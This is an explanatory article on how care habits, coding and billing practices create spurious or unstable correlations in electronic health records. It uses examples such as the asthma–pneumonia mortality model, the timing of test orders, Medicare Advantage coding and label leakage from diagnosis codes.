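# Spurious Correlations in Electronic Health Records and Whether Causal Feature Learning Can Remove Them

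## What is in a health record, and when is a correlation in it spurious?

An electronic health record (EHR) is a digital file of a patient's diagnoses, procedures, tests, drugs and notes, with a time stamp on each entry. Hospitals keep these files to treat patients and bill for their care. Researchers also use them to train prediction models, which estimate the probability of an outcome such as death or a return to hospital within 30 days. The files describe patients' illnesses, but also what clinicians chose to measure and treat, and how a billing office coded the result. A model can therefore predict well from habits of care, then fail at a hospital where those habits differ. Researchers often call the correlations between such habits and the outcome spurious. Causal feature learning is the attempt to train models that rely instead on features that influence the outcome.

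### One hospital stay as data

*MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli et al., 2023) describes a public database of 431,231 stays at a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019, and plots one stay in detail. The patient enters intensive care after a cardiac arrest, moves to a general ward, has an operation, returns to intensive care as planned and then goes home.

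Several computer systems logged this stay. The order system stored each request for a drug, a scan or a consultation with its date and time. Laboratory values cover the whole stay, but frequent vital signs cover only the hours in intensive care. Each bedside measurement has two time stamps, one for when it applied and one for when staff validated it. Prescriptions list the drugs a doctor ordered, and a separate barcode system, which the hospital introduced between 2014 and 2016, records the drugs staff gave. Radiologists wrote free-text reports, and a discharge summary summarizes the stay.

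Diagnosis and procedure codes are standard labels for conditions and interventions, mostly from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). Trained coders read the signed notes and assign up to 39 diagnosis codes per stay, which the hospital uses for billing. The codes are listed roughly in order of importance, but Johnson and colleagues warn that the billing department has little reason to get the ranking right. A pneumonia code is therefore a coder's interpretation of a doctor's account of a patient, and it can become correlated in several ways with factors that have little to do with the lungs.

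The clinical signal is the information in a record that reflects the patient's physiology or disease. The care process is the set of decisions and routines that determine what staff measure, treat and code, and when. The same data can reflect both. In the plotted stay, temperature readings are much more frequent at the start of intensive care because the team was controlling the patient's temperature. The frequency of the readings is due entirely to the care process, and the values are partly due to it.

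### What a risk model takes in and puts out

*Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* (2025) uses the same database for a typical risk model, which predicts death in hospital. The model's inputs are age, gender, ethnic group and the ICD codes for the diagnoses and procedures of each admission. In the simplest encoding, a patient becomes a row of numbers x, with a 1 for every code present and a 0 for every code absent. The outcome y is 1 if the patient died. The model is a function f that turns x into the probability that y is 1.

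Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the f with the smallest average error over the n patients in the pooled training data:

(1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The loss is large when the model gives a low probability of death to a patient who died, or a high one to a patient who lived. It does not depend on why a feature correlates with the outcome. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that a model trained this way will favour an incidental attribute that correlates strongly with the outcome and is easy to learn.

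Developers usually grade the resulting model by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. If the test patients come from the same hospital as the training patients, a local habit that predicts death raises the AUROC just as a physiological sign does. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) argues that strong performance on such metrics may not improve clinical outcomes, and that developers should work backward from the outcomes they want.

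### Four patterns in a causal graph

A causal graph makes the missing "why" explicit. It has a node for each variable and an arrow from A to B if forcing A to a different value, while holding everything else fixed, would change the probability of B. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) introduces causal graphs this way. Four small patterns cover most of the relationships in health records.

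The plainest is a cause: smoking → lung cancer. Change the smoking and the cancer risk changes.

A confounder is a variable that influences both a feature and the outcome, making them correlate. *Causal Machine Learning for Healthcare and Precision Medicine* (Sanchez, Voisey and colleagues, 2022) uses age as an example. Ageing shrinks the brain and also makes Alzheimer's disease more likely, so shrinkage and diagnosis would be correlated even if neither affected the other. In the paper's notation, P(E | C) is the probability of E among patients in whom we observe C, while P(E | do(C)) is the probability of E if we intervene to set C. A randomized trial estimates P(E | do(C)) directly because it assigns C at random, whereas in a health record a doctor decided who got C, usually for reasons also related to E.

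A mediator is a variable through which a cause affects an outcome. For example, beta blockers lower blood pressure, which reduces the risk of stroke. A model that has blood pressure among its inputs may give the drug little weight even though the drug has a real effect, so a low weight is not a good reason to stop prescribing it.

Selection, the least intuitive pattern, can make two unrelated variables correlate in a dataset because both influence who gets into it. Butler and colleagues use the example of heart failure and severe asthma, which they assume are independent in the general population but which both lead to hospital admission. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of 10,000 people have asthma and 10% have heart failure, independently. Then 100 people have both, 900 have only asthma, 900 have only heart failure and 8,100 have neither. If the hospital admits exactly those with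 at least one condition, 10% of its patients with asthma have heart failure, compared with 100% of its other patients, so asthma appears to protect against heart failure. If the hospital also admitted a tenth of the people with neither condition, 53% of its patients without asthma would have heart failure, and the apparent protection would be weaker.

That last step introduces the environment, which is the setting the data come from, such as a particular hospital, insurer or time period. Butler and colleagues add it to the graph as a square node, with arrows to whatever it alters. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The graph helps predict which associations will hold after a shift. Subbaswamy and Saria (2018), in *Counterfactual Normalization*, therefore sort the paths between a feature and the outcome into stable and unstable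 ones. They propose dropping features connected to the outcome by an unstable path.

### Two meanings of "spurious"

Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal but comes from chance or a third variable. Machine-learning researchers usually use the word differently. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers on the subject and noted how each one justified calling a correlation spurious. Generalizability, the requirement that a correlation hold on unseen data, appeared in 126 papers (44%), and relevance to the task in 104. Only 12 papers (4%) used a causal definition.

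Many authors move between two meanings of "spurious": not causal, and liable to change when the data shift. Ye and colleagues use the second in their abstract, where they say spurious features are so named because their correlations tend to change under such shifts, but they open their definition with correlation that does not imply causation. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) infers the second from the first, arguing that natural distribution shifts affect these correlations because they often come from confounders rather than true causal relations. This inference is a fair rule of thumb but not a valid deduction.

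Bell and Wang's counterexample is the correlation between the height of the tides and the brightness of the night, both of which depend on the moon's phase. Changing the tide would not brighten the sky, so a statistician would call the correlation spurious, but it is dependable and works well for prediction.

Symptoms and test results are normally effects of a disease, not causes of it. Butler and colleagues consider a model that predicts severe dementia two years ahead from p-tau217, a biomarker of Alzheimer's disease, and from prescriptions of the drug donepezil. In their causal graph, neurodegeneration causes the biomarker level, the prescription and the dementia, so neither input causes the outcome. They expect the biomarker's relationship to severe dementia to stay the same across clinics. They expect the prescription's to vary, because one clinic may reserve donepezil for advanced symptoms,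 where it signals severe dementia soon, while another prescribes it at the first signs. This argument rests on a graph and not on patient data, but the mechanism is plausible. Keeping only causal features would discard both inputs and lose useful clinical information.

Conversely, a feature can influence the outcome even though its correlation with the outcome varies from place to place. This happens whenever part of that influence comes through what clinicians do, as in the asthma case below.

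For health records, it is most useful to define a spurious correlation as an association that does not come from the feature's effect on the outcome and that can change when care, coding or the patient population changes. An association that meets only the first condition is better called "non-causal", and one that meets only the second is better called "unstable".

### Pneumonia and asthma

In the mid-1990s, a large American project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues built eight models on 9,847 hospital patients and tested them on another 4,352 in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997). The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with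 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that adds up one weight per feature. But the researchers judged the networks too risky to use on patients.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why. The project had also tried rule learning, which Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) applied to hospital data from 1989 in *The use of misclassification costs to learn rule based decision support models*. The learned rules were less accurate than the networks, but people could read them. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. According to Caruana and colleagues, the pattern was real because asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The team assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern, along with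 others that nobody could see.

Invented numbers show how this works.

| | Share given intensive care | Deaths with intensive care | Deaths without it | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 90% | 5% | 20% | 6.5% |
| No asthma | 20% | 4% | 12% | 10.4% |

The last column is a weighted average: 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 20 = 6.5 for the asthmatics, and 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 12 = 10.4 for the others. Asthma raises the risk of death both with and without intensive care. But the asthmatics die less often overall because most of them receive intensive care, and the death rate is lower among patients who do. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

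A model that has asthma among its inputs but not the treatment will predict 6.5% mortality for asthmatics and 10.4% for other patients. Both figures are correct for how often such patients die under present care, which is what ordinary training teaches a model to predict. But a doctor who uses the 6.5% to send an asthmatic home will be misled, since that patient's risk is then closer to 20%. If a hospital gives intensive care to a fraction s of its asthmatics, their mortality is 20 − 15s percent, which equals the other patients' 10.4% at s = 0.64. With the same disease and the same treatment, asthma looks protective above that share and dangerous below it. At a hospital that treats asthmatics like everyone else (s = 0.2), their mortality is 17%.

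In the graph, intensive care is a mediator between asthma and death. The negative association is causal in one sense, because at this hospital asthma leads to the care that saves the patient. Asthma is therefore a causal feature, but the minus sign is spurious because it comes from the admission routine rather than from anything asthma does to the lungs.

Adding the treatment as a model input does not easily solve the problem, because the doctor needs the prediction before deciding on intensive care. The table is also based on the assumption that treated and untreated patients were equally ill to begin with. In practice, doctors choose sicker patients for treatment, so severity confounds the comparison within each column.

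Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which had 14,199 patients, 46 features and 1,542 deaths. They fitted an additive model, which sums one readable curve per feature and a few pairwise terms. The model reached an AUROC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression, and asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. A missing blood urea test, coded as 0 in the dataset, also lowered the predicted risk, presumably because doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look well.

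Their remedy is to set the asthma curve to zero or have an expert redraw it. Setting it to zero only partly fixes the problem, because asthmatics in the invented example would then get about the same prediction as everyone else, roughly half the 20% risk they face without intensive care. Deleting the asthma column and retraining could be worse, since the model may learn the same pattern from correlated features such as wheezing. Caruana and colleagues note that the remaining curves change when someone removes a feature and retrains.

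The intensive-care explanation is plausible, but this dataset cannot test it because its 46 features include no treatments. All the patients were hospital patients, so the claim about asthmatics left at home rests on medical knowledge, not on these records. In a later talk, Caruana (2017) added that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner, which is another explanation for the same result.

*Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* (2021) studied patients with severe sepsis who were already in intensive care. Within 28 days, 21.6% of those with stable asthma died, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. Unequal access to intensive care cannot directly explain that gap, although a lower threshold for admitting patients with asthma could. For COVID-19, the evidence is mixed. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality* (2024)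 pooled Spanish studies and found lower odds of death with asthma (odds ratio 0.78, 95% interval 0.69 to 0.88). *Assessment of the Association of COPD and Asthma with In-Hospital Mortality* (2021) pooled seven studies from three continents and found no clear difference (0.87, 0.68 to 1.10).

Whether the pneumonia model needs repair depends on who uses it. Caruana (2022) calls it a good model for health insurers, who want to predict outcomes under existing care, but says it should be fixed before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

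## How do diagnosis and procedure codes come to carry confounded associations?

An illness is coded in the record after the patient develops symptoms, seeks care, and is tested, diagnosed and treated. Factors other than the disease can affect every step, such as the distance to the clinic, the doctor's suspicions or the terms of the patient's insurance. Any of these factors that also affects the outcome is a confounder. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* (Kervezee, Dashti and colleagues, 2024) points out that records document what happened and when, but not why. The analyst usually has to guess the reason.

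### Sicker patients have longer records

Patients are given codes only when they see a clinician, and sick people see clinicians more often. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (*Hidden in plain sight*, 2014) measured how strongly the amount of data in a record depends on the patient's health. A severity score built from codes would rise with the number of codes, so they needed a measure of health from outside the record. They used the ASA class, a grade that an anaesthetist assigns after examining the patient and drawing on relatives, other doctors, outside records and the hospital's own file.

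The researchers randomly sampled 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia at three New York hospitals. For each patient, they counted the days with a laboratory result and the days with a medication order in the year before anaesthesia.

| ASA class | Patients | Laboratory days (mean) | Ratio to class 1, adjusted | Medication days (mean) | Ratio to class 1, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: healthy | 2,263 | 2.9 | 1.00 | 1.3 | 1.00 |
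| 2: mild disease | 4,779 | 3.0 | 1.47 | 1.6 | 1.74 |
| 3: severe disease | 2,499 | 5.7 | 3.38 | 4.1 | 4.78 |
| 4: constant threat to life | 459 | 9.4 | 5.05 | 7.5 | 6.85 |

After adjustment for age, sex, emergency status, admission type, diagnosis group and procedure group, class 4 patients had 5.05 times the laboratory days and 6.85 times the medication days of class 1 patients. The raw means differ less, probably in part because of pregnancy. Patients with complications of pregnancy and childbirth made up 19% of the sample, and many were presumably in good general health, yet they averaged 6.3 laboratory days, more than patients with circulatory disease (5.2). A long record therefore indicates sickness only on average. The ratios may differ in other settings, since every patient in the study needed anaesthesia and the anaesthetists could see the record when they chose the class.

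Severity of illness confounds the association between codes and death. Sicker patients are more likely to die, and they also see doctors more often, which gives them more chances to receive any given code. Even the code for a trivial skin complaint can therefore predict death.

Researchers can add a selection effect by keeping only patients with "enough" data, as many studies do. Rusanov and colleagues cite one study in which only 59.7% of 122,270 eligible patients met the data requirement. In their own sample, requiring a medication order in the previous year would exclude 54% of patients, mostly the healthier ones. A patient may also have a sparse record because they get care elsewhere. Weber, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records for patients with "complete data"*, warn that a single institution's data can miss critical events for this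 reason.

The bias can also run the other way. Yang, Shi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Joint Modeling of Longitudinal EHR Data with Shared Random Effects*, note that poor access to care may keep some of the sickest people away from clinics. At a hospital where that is common, a short record is associated with worse health.

### The decision to order a test

During a visit, a clinician decides what to measure. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied how much this decision alone reveals. They used the records of 669,452 patients who had contact with two large Boston hospitals between July 2005 and July 2006, and checked whether each record listed the patient as alive in July 2009. Excluding HIV tests, they examined all 272 laboratory tests that had numeric results and that doctors had ordered for at least 1,000 of the patients that year. For each patient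 and test, they picked one order at random and looked up the previous order of the same test, if there was one.

In their first experiment, a logistic regression predicted survival from age, sex, race and whether the test appeared in the record, without using its result. The test's presence was significantly associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests (86%), after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Patients who had the test were more likely to die for 211 of these tests and less likely to die for the other 22. Among the 211, blood gas tests had some of the strongest associations. The 22 included cholesterol and prostate tests, which doctors at the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups.

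The researchers then compared how well a test's timing and its result predicted survival. One model used the test's value and any flag for being too high or too low, while the other used the hour, the weekday and the time since the previous test of the same kind. Both also included age, sex and race. The researchers could fit these models for 210 tests, and for 174 of those, adding timing or results improved predictions over age, sex and race alone. Timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of the 174 (68%). But each added information the other lacked, since the best model for 127 of the 210 tests used both.

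Among patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% survived. Even patients with abnormal counts at 4 pm had higher survival, at 93.0% for low counts and 91.4% for high ones. Doctors seldom order blood tests at 4 am for people they believe to be well. Many of the early tests came from patients already in the hospital, but that explained only part of the pattern.

The 68% figure depends heavily on the interval between tests, which is informative because a doctor who repeats a test within a day is usually worried. When Agniel and colleagues used single orders, with no earlier test for comparison, the result or its flag was the best single predictor for 126 tests, and the hour or weekday was best for almost as many (118). With pairs of orders, the interval was the best single predictor for 76 tests, more than any other variable.

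The study may overstate what timing would add to a full record, because each model used one test in isolation, without diagnoses or drugs. Some blood values also vary naturally over the day. The study examined laboratory orders rather than diagnosis codes, and it cites earlier work by Dahlem which found that the timing of diagnosis codes had relatively little predictive value. Agniel and colleagues say that a survival model built on such data might be useful only at the two hospitals that supplied it.

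### Why a missing test is not a random gap

If a laboratory technician drops a tube of blood, the gap in the record is random. Patients whose results are lost this way resemble the other patients, so the average of the other results is a fair guess at the missing value. When nobody orders the test, the gap usually exists because a clinician thought the test unnecessary. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (Zheng, 2026) counts this judgement among the most consequential hidden structures in these data.

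In an invented example, doctors measure lactate, a marker of shock, only in the 20% of patients who look very ill. The tested patients average 3.0, and the others would have averaged 1.0. The true mean is 1.4, but an analyst who fills the gaps with the tested patients' average assigns 3.0 to every untested patient, which makes four patients in five look much sicker than they are. Marking the gaps with a special value avoids that error but shows the model which patients the doctor chose to test, as happened with the missing urea tests in the pneumonia data. Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026), in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, call the result of a test that nobody performed undefined rather than missing.

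Visits and tests are separate decisions, and it matters that an analyst treats them so. In All of Us, a large American research programme, Yang and colleagues looked at patients with at least one glucose result and found that the median patient had glucose measured at only 9.1% of outpatient visits. Their statistical model gives each patient an unobserved number U, which stands for frailty and anything else that the record leaves out:

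- the rate of visits is proportional to exp(σU);
- the chance of a measurement at a visit depends on δU;
- the level of the biomarker shifts with θU.

If σ, δ and θ are all positive, frail patients come more often, have more tests per visit and have higher values, so the recorded values are too high on average. The researchers compared 20 existing methods in simulations. Methods that corrected only for irregular visits could be more biased than methods that corrected nothing, because they assume that every visit produces a measurement and so attribute to the visits a distortion that comes from the testing. The researchers' own method was approximately unbiased when the simulated data followed its assumptions and less biased than the other methods when the data did not, but real records do not show whether those assumptions hold.

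### Suspicions that turn into diagnoses

A test can also add a diagnosis code to a patient's record, whatever the result. Kervezee and colleagues give the example of sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Clinics need a sleep apnoea code to get paid for the examination, so the code may mean only that a doctor wanted to check. The code then correlates with whatever made the doctor suspect sleep apnoea, such as obesity, and with easy access to a sleep laboratory. As a result, a model may attribute deaths caused by obesity to sleep apnoea.

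The rules on doubtful diagnoses also depend on the setting. Under official American guidelines, hospital coders record a diagnosis that is still "probable" or "suspected" at discharge as if it were established, but outpatient coders do not. A suspected pneumonia is therefore coded as pneumonia after a hospital stay and as cough or fever after a clinic visit. Since hospital patients are sicker, part of the risk associated with the pneumonia code comes from the care setting.

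### Procedures follow severity

The severity problem from the asthma example applies to procedure codes in general. The severity of a patient's illness affects both whether they get a procedure and whether they die. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, because the reason for a procedure (its indication) also affects the outcome.

A hypothetical hospital has 1,000 severe and 9,000 mild cases of a lung disease. It puts 80% of the severe patients on a ventilator and none of the mild ones. Of the severe patients, 40% die with the ventilator and 60% without it, while 2% of the mild patients die. Ventilation saves lives here, but 40% of ventilated patients die, compared with 3.3% of all others, so the procedure code is associated with a twelvefold higher risk of death. At another hospital, which has the same patients but ventilates only 40% of the severe ones, the figures are 40%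 and 5.6%, and the ratio falls to seven. The code's association with death has the wrong sign at both hospitals, and its size depends on how often each hospital ventilates severe patients.

For most procedures, it is hard to tell how much of an association comes from the indication, because the procedure itself may have a large effect. Blood tests are a useful exception, since taking a small sample barely affects survival. In the Boston data, after adjustment for age, sex and race, the odds of dying were 1.45 times as high for patients who had a white blood cell count as for those who did not. Nearly all of that excess must come from the reasons for ordering the test. The confounding is probably much larger for a ventilator or an operation, where the reasons are much graver.

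Adjusting for severity would solve the problem if the record contained it, but *Methodological challenges in studying disease processes using observational cohort data* warns that health records may lack important confounders related to treatment. Researchers can sometimes check for this kind of confounding. Kervezee and colleagues discuss a study of 1.5 million people in which COVID-19 vaccination around midday seemed to protect better than vaccination in the evening. A person's job could affect both the time of the appointment and exposure to the virus, so the study used each group's infections in the first 14 days after the first dose, before any protection was likely, as a baseline. Researchers can't use this check for an emergency operation because it takes effect immediately.

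### What the insurer pays for

Someone then turns the notes into codes, and money affects how thoroughly they do it. Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over, illustrates this because it pays in two ways. In traditional Medicare, doctors and outpatient clinics mostly bill by procedure, so they gain little by listing every diagnosis. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers receive a fixed sum for each member, and the sum rises with the member's diagnosis codes.

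*The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which reports to Congress, gives the example of an 80-year-old man with uncomplicated diabetes. An insurer would have received $8,010 for him in 2022, or $11,630 if he also had a code for vascular disease. Risk scores summarize such codes, and MedPAC estimates that extra coding made the scores of Medicare Advantage members 17% higher in 2023 than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. It estimates 14% for 2024 and projects 10% for 2026. Insurers differed widely, and in 2024 the ten largest ranged from about 8% below traditional Medicare to about 20% above it.

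"Similar" means people of the same age, sex, eligibility for Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) and residence in an institution or at home. MedPAC attributes any remaining difference to coding, which would be wrong if Medicare Advantage members were sicker. *Prevalence of Chronic Medical Conditions Among Medicare Advantage and Traditional Medicare Beneficiaries* (Oseran and colleagues, 2025) compared the two groups in a nationally representative study from 2015 to 2018. Obesity, high blood pressure, high blood lipids and chronic kidney disease were no more common in Medicare Advantage, although diabetes was. Yet MedPAC cites work by Kronick and colleagues (2025) in which Medicare Advantage insurers reported obesity 96% more often than traditional Medicare, and moderate (stage 3) kidney disease 56% more often. The Oseran study could not compare severity, but gaps that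 large are hard to explain except by coding.

Many of the extra codes come from searches that traditional Medicare has little reason to make. Insurers pay staff to review charts for diagnoses missing from claims. In 2022 these reviews found 33.2 million diagnoses that affect payment, and 9.0 million of them appeared in no other record of care from a doctor or hospital that year. Health risk assessments, which rely partly on patients' own reports, added another 5.7 million that appeared nowhere else. MedPAC attributes about half of the 2023 coding gap to these two sources.

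A patient's codes can change even when the patient does not. The clearest evidence comes from a study by Meyers and colleagues (2025), which MedPAC also describes. When patients' doctors joined a corporate primary care practice, the patients' risk scores were 25% higher after two years and 35% higher after five. The patients did not use more care, and their prescription-based risk scores did not rise.

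Traditional Medicare under-reports diagnoses, so the extra codes from a thorough insurer may be closer to the truth. But the same code, or its absence, means different things under different insurers, which is a problem for a prediction model. The insurer can also be a confounder, because enrolment is not random. MedPAC estimates that people who join Medicare Advantage would cost about 9% less than their risk scores predict even if their insurer did nothing. Pooled data therefore contain one group with many codes and comparatively low costs, and a model trained on these data can underestimate the cost of the coded conditions.

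Missing codes also distort the weights of the codes that remain. The government's payment model learns its weights from traditional Medicare, and MedPAC explains that when a diagnosis goes unreported there, its cost ends up in the weights of other components. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people have condition A, which costs $2,000 a year, and 50 of them also have condition B, which costs another $4,000. If doctors code B in only 25 of the 50, the 75 people with just an A code cost $3,333 on average, and the model learns that cost for A. For a Medicare Advantage insurer that has the same mix of patients but codes all 50 cases of B, the model predicts $466,667 when the actual cost is $400,000, an error of 17%. *Exposure to the new Medicare Advantage risk adjustment model varies across insurers* says the core assumption behind these payments is that the same diagnosed conditions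 imply the same underlying health in traditional Medicare and Medicare Advantage, which is false in this example because some people with just an A code in traditional Medicare also have B.

### Codes and habits change

American hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the ICD in October 2015, and the number of diagnosis codes rose from about 14,000 to about 70,000. Some of the new codes classify diseases by different criteria instead of subdividing the old codes. The ninth edition classified asthma mainly by its presumed origin, as extrinsic (allergic) or intrinsic, while the American version of the tenth classifies it by severity and persistence, which a conversion table cannot supply for older records if nobody recorded them. The Boston database from the previous section spans the change, so it contains codes from both editions. If treatment improved over the years it covers,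 the newer codes will be associated with lower mortality for reasons unrelated to the diseases they name, because calendar time affects both the code and the outcome.

Payment rules change what coders look for, even when the code book stays the same. From 2024 to 2026, Medicare phased in a new payment model that dropped about 2,000 diagnosis codes insurers could easily use to raise payments, according to *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage* (Adler, Feyman and Ippolito, 2026). When MedPAC scored the same people's 2024 data under both models, the coding gap between Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare was about 18% with the old list of diagnoses and about 9% with the new one. So about half of the apparent difference in health between the two groups depended on which codes the government chose to count. Medicare also removed angina, which the most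 intensive insurers coded 2.5 times as often as traditional Medicare, and gave diabetes the same weight with or without complications. With these changes, regulators did by hand roughly what Subbaswamy and Saria recommend for features on unstable paths.

The improvement may not last. When an earlier revision removed some diagnoses, the coding gap grew faster between 2014 and 2015, as insurers and doctors adapted to the new list. MedPAC expects a 4% excess in risk scores to remain in 2026 after the legally required correction. Adler and colleagues discuss an estimate by Albanese and colleagues of only 1.5 to 2.0 percentage points, but they think this is probably too low because it assumes that insurers will not change their behaviour. MedPAC's estimate does not explicitly account for insurers' response either.

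Habits of care also change. Agniel and colleagues cite studies of routine records showing that payments for depression screening greatly increased new depression diagnoses, and that opioid prescribing rose between 2005 and 2012 at rates that varied between practices. A model trained before such payments began would later be applied to records with many more depression codes, attached on average to milder cases.

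### When the outcome is also a code

Many models predict an outcome that researchers define by a code, such as a new diagnosis of diabetes within a year. The code's date is the date of diagnosis, but the disease may have begun long before. Because doctors diagnose diabetes with a blood test, a model trained on such labels partly predicts which patients will soon have one.

Unequal coding also distorts how common the outcome seems to be. If p is the true share of patients with the disease, the share with a code is

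p × (share of cases coded) + (1 − p) × (share of healthy patients wrongly coded).

A disease can affect 10% of patients under each of two insurers but be recorded at different rates. If the first insurer's doctors code half the cases and make no false entries, 5% of patients get the label. If the second insurer's doctors code 90% of cases and wrongly code 2% of healthy patients, 10.8% get it. A model trained on both sets of records will predict about twice the risk for the second group. Testing it on more records from the same insurers will seem to confirm this difference, because the test labels contain the same errors.

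Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011), in *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*, measured the effect of such errors using data from a pneumonia study that had a trusted reference standard. A simple automated approach came close to the reference overall, but errors in a minority of cases substantially shifted measured mortality. Manual review found mistakes in who counted as a pneumonia patient and in how the data described those patients. A narrower definition improved the result, but the researchers caution that a much narrower group may have its own biases that are hard to estimate.

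Readmission is an unreliable label for a different reason, because a hospital may never learn that its former patient was admitted to another one. Death is more reliable, since it does not depend on a coder's judgement, but the record can still miss it. The two Boston hospitals learned of most deaths by matching patients' personal details against a federal file, and a wrong or missing detail could leave a dead patient listed as alive.

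## What shows that prediction models exploit these associations?

A model may not use a confounded association that exists in its training data. For example, a sepsis model may have access to every blood culture order but get most of its accuracy from temperature and blood pressure. Researchers have three main ways to test whether a model uses such an association, and none is conclusive alone.

Researchers can train a model only on data about the care process, such as which tests doctors ordered and when, without the results, as Agniel and colleagues did with laboratory tests in Boston. If the model predicts well, these data contain a lot of information about the outcome, but a model trained on the full record may not use them. Suppose doctors order a lactate test exactly when a patient's blood pressure falls below a certain level. A model trained only on the orders will make the same predictions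 as one trained only on whether blood pressure fell below that level, so researchers cannot tell from the models' accuracy which input a model trained on both would use.

Researchers can also delete everthat staff entered after they began to suspect the disease, then measure accuracy again. If accuracy falls sharply, the model may have depended on their suspicion. But the model also has less data after the deletion and must predict earlier, when the disease has had less time to produce signs. Even a model that used only vital signs would probably become less accurate.

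The most direct test is to change an institutional detail in a patient's record, such as the insurer or the ward, and keep everything else the same. If the predicted risk changes, the model uses that detail. The detail may still be medically relevant, since a person's insurer can reflect their income, and income affects health. An unchanged prediction does not rule out that the model relies on the insurer, because it may infer the insurer from the pattern of codes. Some edits produce impossible patients, such as a newborn on a geriatric ward, and the model's predictions for them matter little.

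### Leakage, suspicion and lost accuracy

Two other findings are easily mistaken for a model's use of clinician behaviour. One is label leakage, in which the training data contain information about the outcome that would not be available at the time of prediction. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (2024) describes a common case, in which researchers cut the records of sepsis patients at the onset of sepsis but keep the full stays of everyone else. The model can then identify patients who did not get sepsis from events typical of the end of a stay, such as weaning from a ventilator. Accuracy will be lower at the bedside, even in the hospital that supplied the data, because the patient's stay has not ended yet.

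A blood culture order, by contrast, is in the record as soon as the doctor places it. A model can use it in real time, and the prediction may stay accurate as long as doctors order cultures for the same reasons. But doctors may already suspect what the model predicts.

The other finding, a loss of accuracy at another site, is not enough to identify the cause. Leakage or reliance on local habits can cause the loss, but so can sicker patients, different laboratory equipment or a different definition of the outcome.

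### Codes written after the patient has left

The clearest evidence that models rely on diagnosis codes comes from leakage. Coders usually assign ICD codes after discharge, without recording when doctors made the diagnosis. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (2025) therefore advises against using them to predict events during the same stay. But in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that 40.2% of published models predicting outcomes within the same admission used ICD codes as inputs.

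They then tested how such codes affect models in a study of 180,640 patients. Models trained on the codes predicted death in hospital with high accuracy, and the most important codes included brain death and an encounter for palliative care. The outcome is already known by the time a coder enters "brain death". The mortality model in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* also uses codes from the same admission.

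In principle, developers can remove the leak simply by restricting the inputs to codes from earlier admissions, but this does not remove the confounding in those codes.

### Predicting from the bill

A hospital bill lists what staff did for a patient but not what they found. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, used bills to test how well a model can predict from clinicians' actions without any results. Their data covered 42.9 million stays of more than one day at 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018. The first-day charges of one heart attack patient include an electrocardiogram, two tests for troponin (a marker of heart damage), a blood culture, aspirin, heparin and a room with heart monitoring. The list contains no test results or vital signs, but a reader can guess from it what the doctors suspected.

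The researchers trained a neural network on the charges from the first calendar day, along with age, sex, race, insurance and admission details. They compared its results with the best published results of a model by Rajkomar and colleagues (2018), which used full records from two hospitals, including notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

| Outcome | AUROC, first-day charges | AUROC, full records |
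|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Long stay (about a week or more) | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The charges model had roughly 100 recorded events per stay, while the full records held more than 200,000 data points per patient. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that models with similar accuracy may get their signal by "looking over clinician's shoulders", and that a model should exceed that accuracy before anyone uses it to guide individual decisions.

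"Close" overstates how similar the results for mortality were. An AUROC of 0.89 means the model ranks 11% of patient pairs in the wrong order, compared with 5% at 0.95, so using the full record more than halves the ranking errors. The two models also used different patients, and each had some advantage in the comparison. For a patient who arrived at 11:30 pm, the charges model had half an hour of data, while the full-record model had 24 hours.

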